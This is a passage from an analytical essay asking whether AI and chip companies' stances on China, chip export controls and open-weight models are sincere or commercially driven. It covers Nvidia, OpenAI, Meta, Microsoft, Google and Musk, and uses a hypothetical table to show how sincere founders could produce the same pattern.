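| Nvidia | AI chips (2026) | $17.1 billion in sales (year to January 2025) | Wants to sell, accepts licensing (December 2026) | Led the letter in favour (July 2026) | For selling American chips everywhere (2025) |

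### Chips and open models

Nvidia has the most money at stake. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would bring in $22 billion. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel helped direct a campaign, through an industry association, to keep sales to China legal. The campaign cost nearly $10.5 million, about 0.05% of what those chips might earn.

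Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban would surrender the world's largest chip market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's do. He has also called worries about military use overblown, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. His market argument is reasonable, and he may well believe it.

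But Huang seems to have made little effort to check facts that could undermine his argument. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China wasn't training weapons on American chips. On 1 December 2026 two House committees questioned him under oath. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he knew nothing of China's Ministry of State Security or of the laws that oblige Chinese citizens to help it. He also said he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal. The chairmen want tighter controls and chose the excerpts, so they may have picked his worst moments. If the summary is fair, though,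 his answers fit motivated belief better than lying, because he had spent years assuring Washington that selling these chips was safe without learning how the Chinese state could use them.

Companies that buy chips have the opposite interest. In November 2025 Microsoft backed the proposed GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Yet Transformer notes that a trade group representing Microsoft, Amazon and Meta has resisted stronger export controls. Both positions suit a cloud company, which wants more chips for itself and few limits on where it can build data centres. AMD, which also sells AI chips, takes a milder position than Nvidia. Axios reported that its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in September 2025 that AMD's most advanced chips should stay under controls, but that getting American technology "out into the world" was a good thing.

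Positions on open-weight models follow a similar pattern. Nvidia benefits when any company gives a model away, because people need chips to run it. In July 2026, Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, wanted compulsory tests.

Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, so their signatures are more surprising. But signing a letter commits a company to little, and both companies give away smaller models. OpenAI's signature is also uncertain, because The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* says the company was absent from an industry letter backing American open models. OpenAI may have signed late, or the two outlets may mean different letters.

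### Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Demis Hassabis talks about China less combatively than the other lab leaders. Frontier Voices, an unsigned collection of their statements, describes him as promoting international cooperation and treating the contest as less of a zero-sum race. Google's business does not obviously require this stance, so he may simply believe it. It also carries little commercial risk for Google, whose advertising profits pay for its data centres. Hassabis is British and runs DeepMind from London, so a call for America to win would sound odd coming from him. His most concrete proposal of 2026 was nevertheless for an American standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release.

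Google has cited the race with China when it had something to protect. Its March 2025 submission on AI policy barely mentioned China. Five weeks later, in April, a court was about to consider remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search, including a possible break-up, and the company wrote that the Justice Department's proposals would hold it back in a global race with China. Different staff probably wrote the two documents, but little about China had changed between them.

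Elon Musk's public remarks fit Tesla's interests better than xAI's. In July 2017 he privately warned OpenAI's co-founders about China. A year later Tesla agreed to build a factory in Shanghai. By 2024 the factory made about half of Tesla's cars, and Tesla earned 21% of its revenue in China. In a public conversation with two congressmen in July 2023, Musk said that China was on "team humanity" when it came to AI, and admitted that he had vested interests there. He expressed alarm about China in private and praised it in public, as one would expect if the factory had made him careful. But he may have stopped worrying about China before he chose to build the factory.

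In January 2026 Musk predicted that China would have far more AI computing power than anyone else if current trends continued, because it adds electricity so quickly. He favours responding with solar power and data centres in orbit. Tesla sells solar equipment, and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, plans the orbital data centres. He has not campaigned for chip controls, which might provoke Beijing to retaliate against Tesla.

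Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and many of its former researchers went on to lead Chinese AI companies. *The New York Times* reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated what to do with the laboratory. They kept it open but restricted work on sensitive subjects such as facial recognition. Access to talented researchers can explain the decision, but sales can't, because China brings in so little of Microsoft's revenue. The laboratory would be hard to justify for anyone who expected superintelligence to decide the AI race with China. It fits better with the view of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who sees the race as one for market share.

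Another Microsoft practice is awkward on either view. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that the company had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's computer systems, under American supervisors who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days. Smith had spoken to senators about the race with China two months before the report. He may not have known about the engineers, but a company that saw China as a grave threat should have checked who was maintaining those systems.

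### OpenAI's silence on chip controls

In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* that this support faded. A policy framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 had a single line about strengthening controls and did not name China. By October, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for controls, just as lawmakers prepared to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One aide said that OpenAI's silence was helping Nvidia.

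Altman had given Politico his view earlier that month. According to Huxiu's version, he objects to the idea that only Americans should benefit from AI. He says many people still think about chips the way their predecessors thought about uranium centrifuges. But a company can train a model in one country and send the weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another over a cable, so he doubts that blocking hardware alone can solve the long-term problem.

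He is right about the cable, but his example supports tighter controls at least as well as looser ones. If a Chinese lab can rent chips in Malaysia and send the model home, Washington could restrict such rentals, as Amodei has asked. China would still need chips at home to run the model for millions of users. Amodei and most other supporters of controls also don't say that only Americans should benefit.

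OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease. Politics mattered too, since Trump was close to Huang and a lobbyist told Politico there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." Anthropic had also received investment from Nvidia, but it backed several of the chip bills and in September left a trade group that was trying to soften them.

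However, Altman voiced his doubts more than five weeks before Nvidia announced its plan to invest in OpenAI. He told reporters at a dinner on 14 August 2025 that tighter chip controls alone would not slow Beijing, according to Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge* quotes him as saying that "maybe people build fabs [chip factories] or find workarounds." The two companies may already have been talking, but Altman was departing from OpenAI's official position, so the doubts were probably his own. They don't explain the company's silence, though, because OpenAI could have told Congress if it had changed its mind about controls.

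Its employees were unsure where it stood. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, posted a news story on the company's Slack about the changing position and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

*OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that by 13 November OpenAI was supporting an initiative in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips. In the three weeks since Politico's story, Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Huang had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, though Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its board. Many Republicans also wanted tighter controls, so supporting such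 controls had become much safer.

The news also contained some evidence about China, since *The New York Times* had found that firms with ties to suppliers of China's military were among the approved buyers of Nvidia's chips. But the same newspaper had reported in June that the Chinese military had been openly seeking the chips since 2019. A sincere supporter of controls might have kept quiet in October to save his influence for a fight he could win. Even so, OpenAI's position followed the risk of offending Trump and Nvidia more closely than it followed China's actions.

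### Zuckerberg before and after Beijing turned him away

Mark Zuckerberg's jog through Tiananmen Square in 2016 was part of a long campaign to bring Facebook back to China, which had blocked it in 2009. He had learned Mandarin and answered questions in it at Tsinghua University. *The New York Times* reported in November 2016 that Facebook had built software to hide posts from users in specific places, to try to satisfy Chinese censors.

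Mark Zuckerberg was still trying to get Facebook into China when he warned senators about Chinese competitors in April 2018. That July, Facebook registered a $30 million subsidiary in Hangzhou, but Chinese officials withdrew their approval within days. A company can fear its Chinese rivals and still want to enter their market. But for at least three months, Zuckerberg was using Chinese competition as an argument against restricting Facebook while seeking China's permission to operate there.

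In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, Mark Zuckerberg said that Beijing had never let Facebook in and that this gave him more freedom to speak out. He also criticised Chinese censorship, including on TikTok, which was by then taking young users from Facebook. He was in effect admitting that commercial interest had kept him quiet. A company's interests can lead its head to hide a sincere opinion as well as to feign one, so his criticism in 2019 may have been closer to what he thought than his earlier courtesy.

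Meta still depends on Chinese advertisers, many of them exporters looking for customers abroad. They supplied about 11% of its revenue in 2024, or more than $18 billion. Turning them away would cost Meta far more than Anthropic says it lost by excluding Chinese-owned customers. Meta also has less reason to do so, because selling advertisements helps Chinese AI much less than selling access to Claude. Still, Meta's warnings about China have not cost it this revenue.

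Meta's position on open models has also changed. In July 2024, when the company was giving away its Llama models, Zuckerberg published an essay defending the practice. He said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He also rejected the objection that open models help China, arguing that Chinese spies would steal closed models anyway and that keeping models closed would mainly hurt America and its allies.

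Meta's strategy then changed. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and the company began spending far more on researchers and data centres. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, though it said it hoped to release later versions openly. Zuckerberg's argument that secrecy was useless against Chinese spies applied to Muse Spark as much as it had to Llama. If that was why he released Llama, he should have explained why secrecy had become worthwhile.

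Meta already had a closed model to sell when it signed Huang's letter in July 2026. That month, Zuckerberg also published an essay presenting widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. A fully opportunistic company might have switched by then to warning that open models help China. Zuckerberg has kept arguing publicly for openness after Meta moved away from it in practice, perhaps because he believes the argument or because he still expects to release some models.

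### How sincere people could produce the same pattern

Companies' positions could match their interests even if everyone told the truth, because founders' beliefs affect which businesses they choose. Someone who thinks Chinese AI is a grave danger is unlikely to start a company that needs Chinese customers, while a founder who thinks trade makes countries safer may readily do so.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 founders fear Chinese AI and another 100 don't. Each can start a company that sells closed models in America and gains from chip controls, or one that sells worldwide and loses from them. Founders who fear Chinese AI have an 80% chance of choosing the American business, and the others have a 30% chance.

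| | Fear Chinese AI | Do not | Share who favour controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell closed models in America | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Sell worldwide | 20 | 70 | 22% |

If all the founders say exactly what they think, those who gain from controls are still more than three times as likely as the others to favour controls. An observer who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that most of the founders were speaking out of commercial interest.

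Hiring strengthens the pattern. A company's statements become more uniform when people who agree with it join and those who disagree leave, even if nobody is pretending. Tarun Chhabra, who explained Anthropic's customer ban to the Senate, had worked at the White House when it introduced the 2022 chip controls, and Transformer names him among the people behind them. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because of its statements about China. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump that America must win the "AI War", joined Meta in June 2025 to run its AI work.

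People in different businesses also see different evidence. Nvidia's sales staff know which Chinese customers are turning to Huawei, so they see how a ban might hurt America. Anthropic's security staff see Chinese labs using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Each group may honestly overestimate the importance of what it sees every day.

Changes within one company help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that 50 of the founders who sell closed models in America unexpectedly begin to earn most of their money in China. About 36 of them will still favour controls if they say what they believe, but the number should fall to about 11 or lower if they say whatever suits their business.

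Such changes are a fair test only if the founder didn't cause them. Musk chose to build in Shanghai, so his softer language may reflect a belief that led him to build there. Zuckerberg was shut out of China against his wishes and became more critical afterwards. OpenAI resumed its support for controls within days of Huang's resignation and the Democrats' victory, neither of which it caused. The Zuckerberg and OpenAI cases are therefore better evidence of commercial interest than the contrast between Nvidia and Anthropic, though the leaders in both were also learning new facts.

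There are too few companies for statistics to help. Only Nvidia and Anthropic have interests simple enough to predict a clear position on chips. If each had chosen its position by tossing a coin, there would have been a one in four chance that both matched the prediction. Adding Microsoft, a buyer that wants chips for itself, lowers that chance to one in eight, but it is easy to find an interest that explains a position once the position is known.

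The companies are also financially tied to each other. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic alone spent more on federal lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). But these totals don't show which company cares most, because they can miss money spent through trade associations, which Nvidia has used to lobby on chips.
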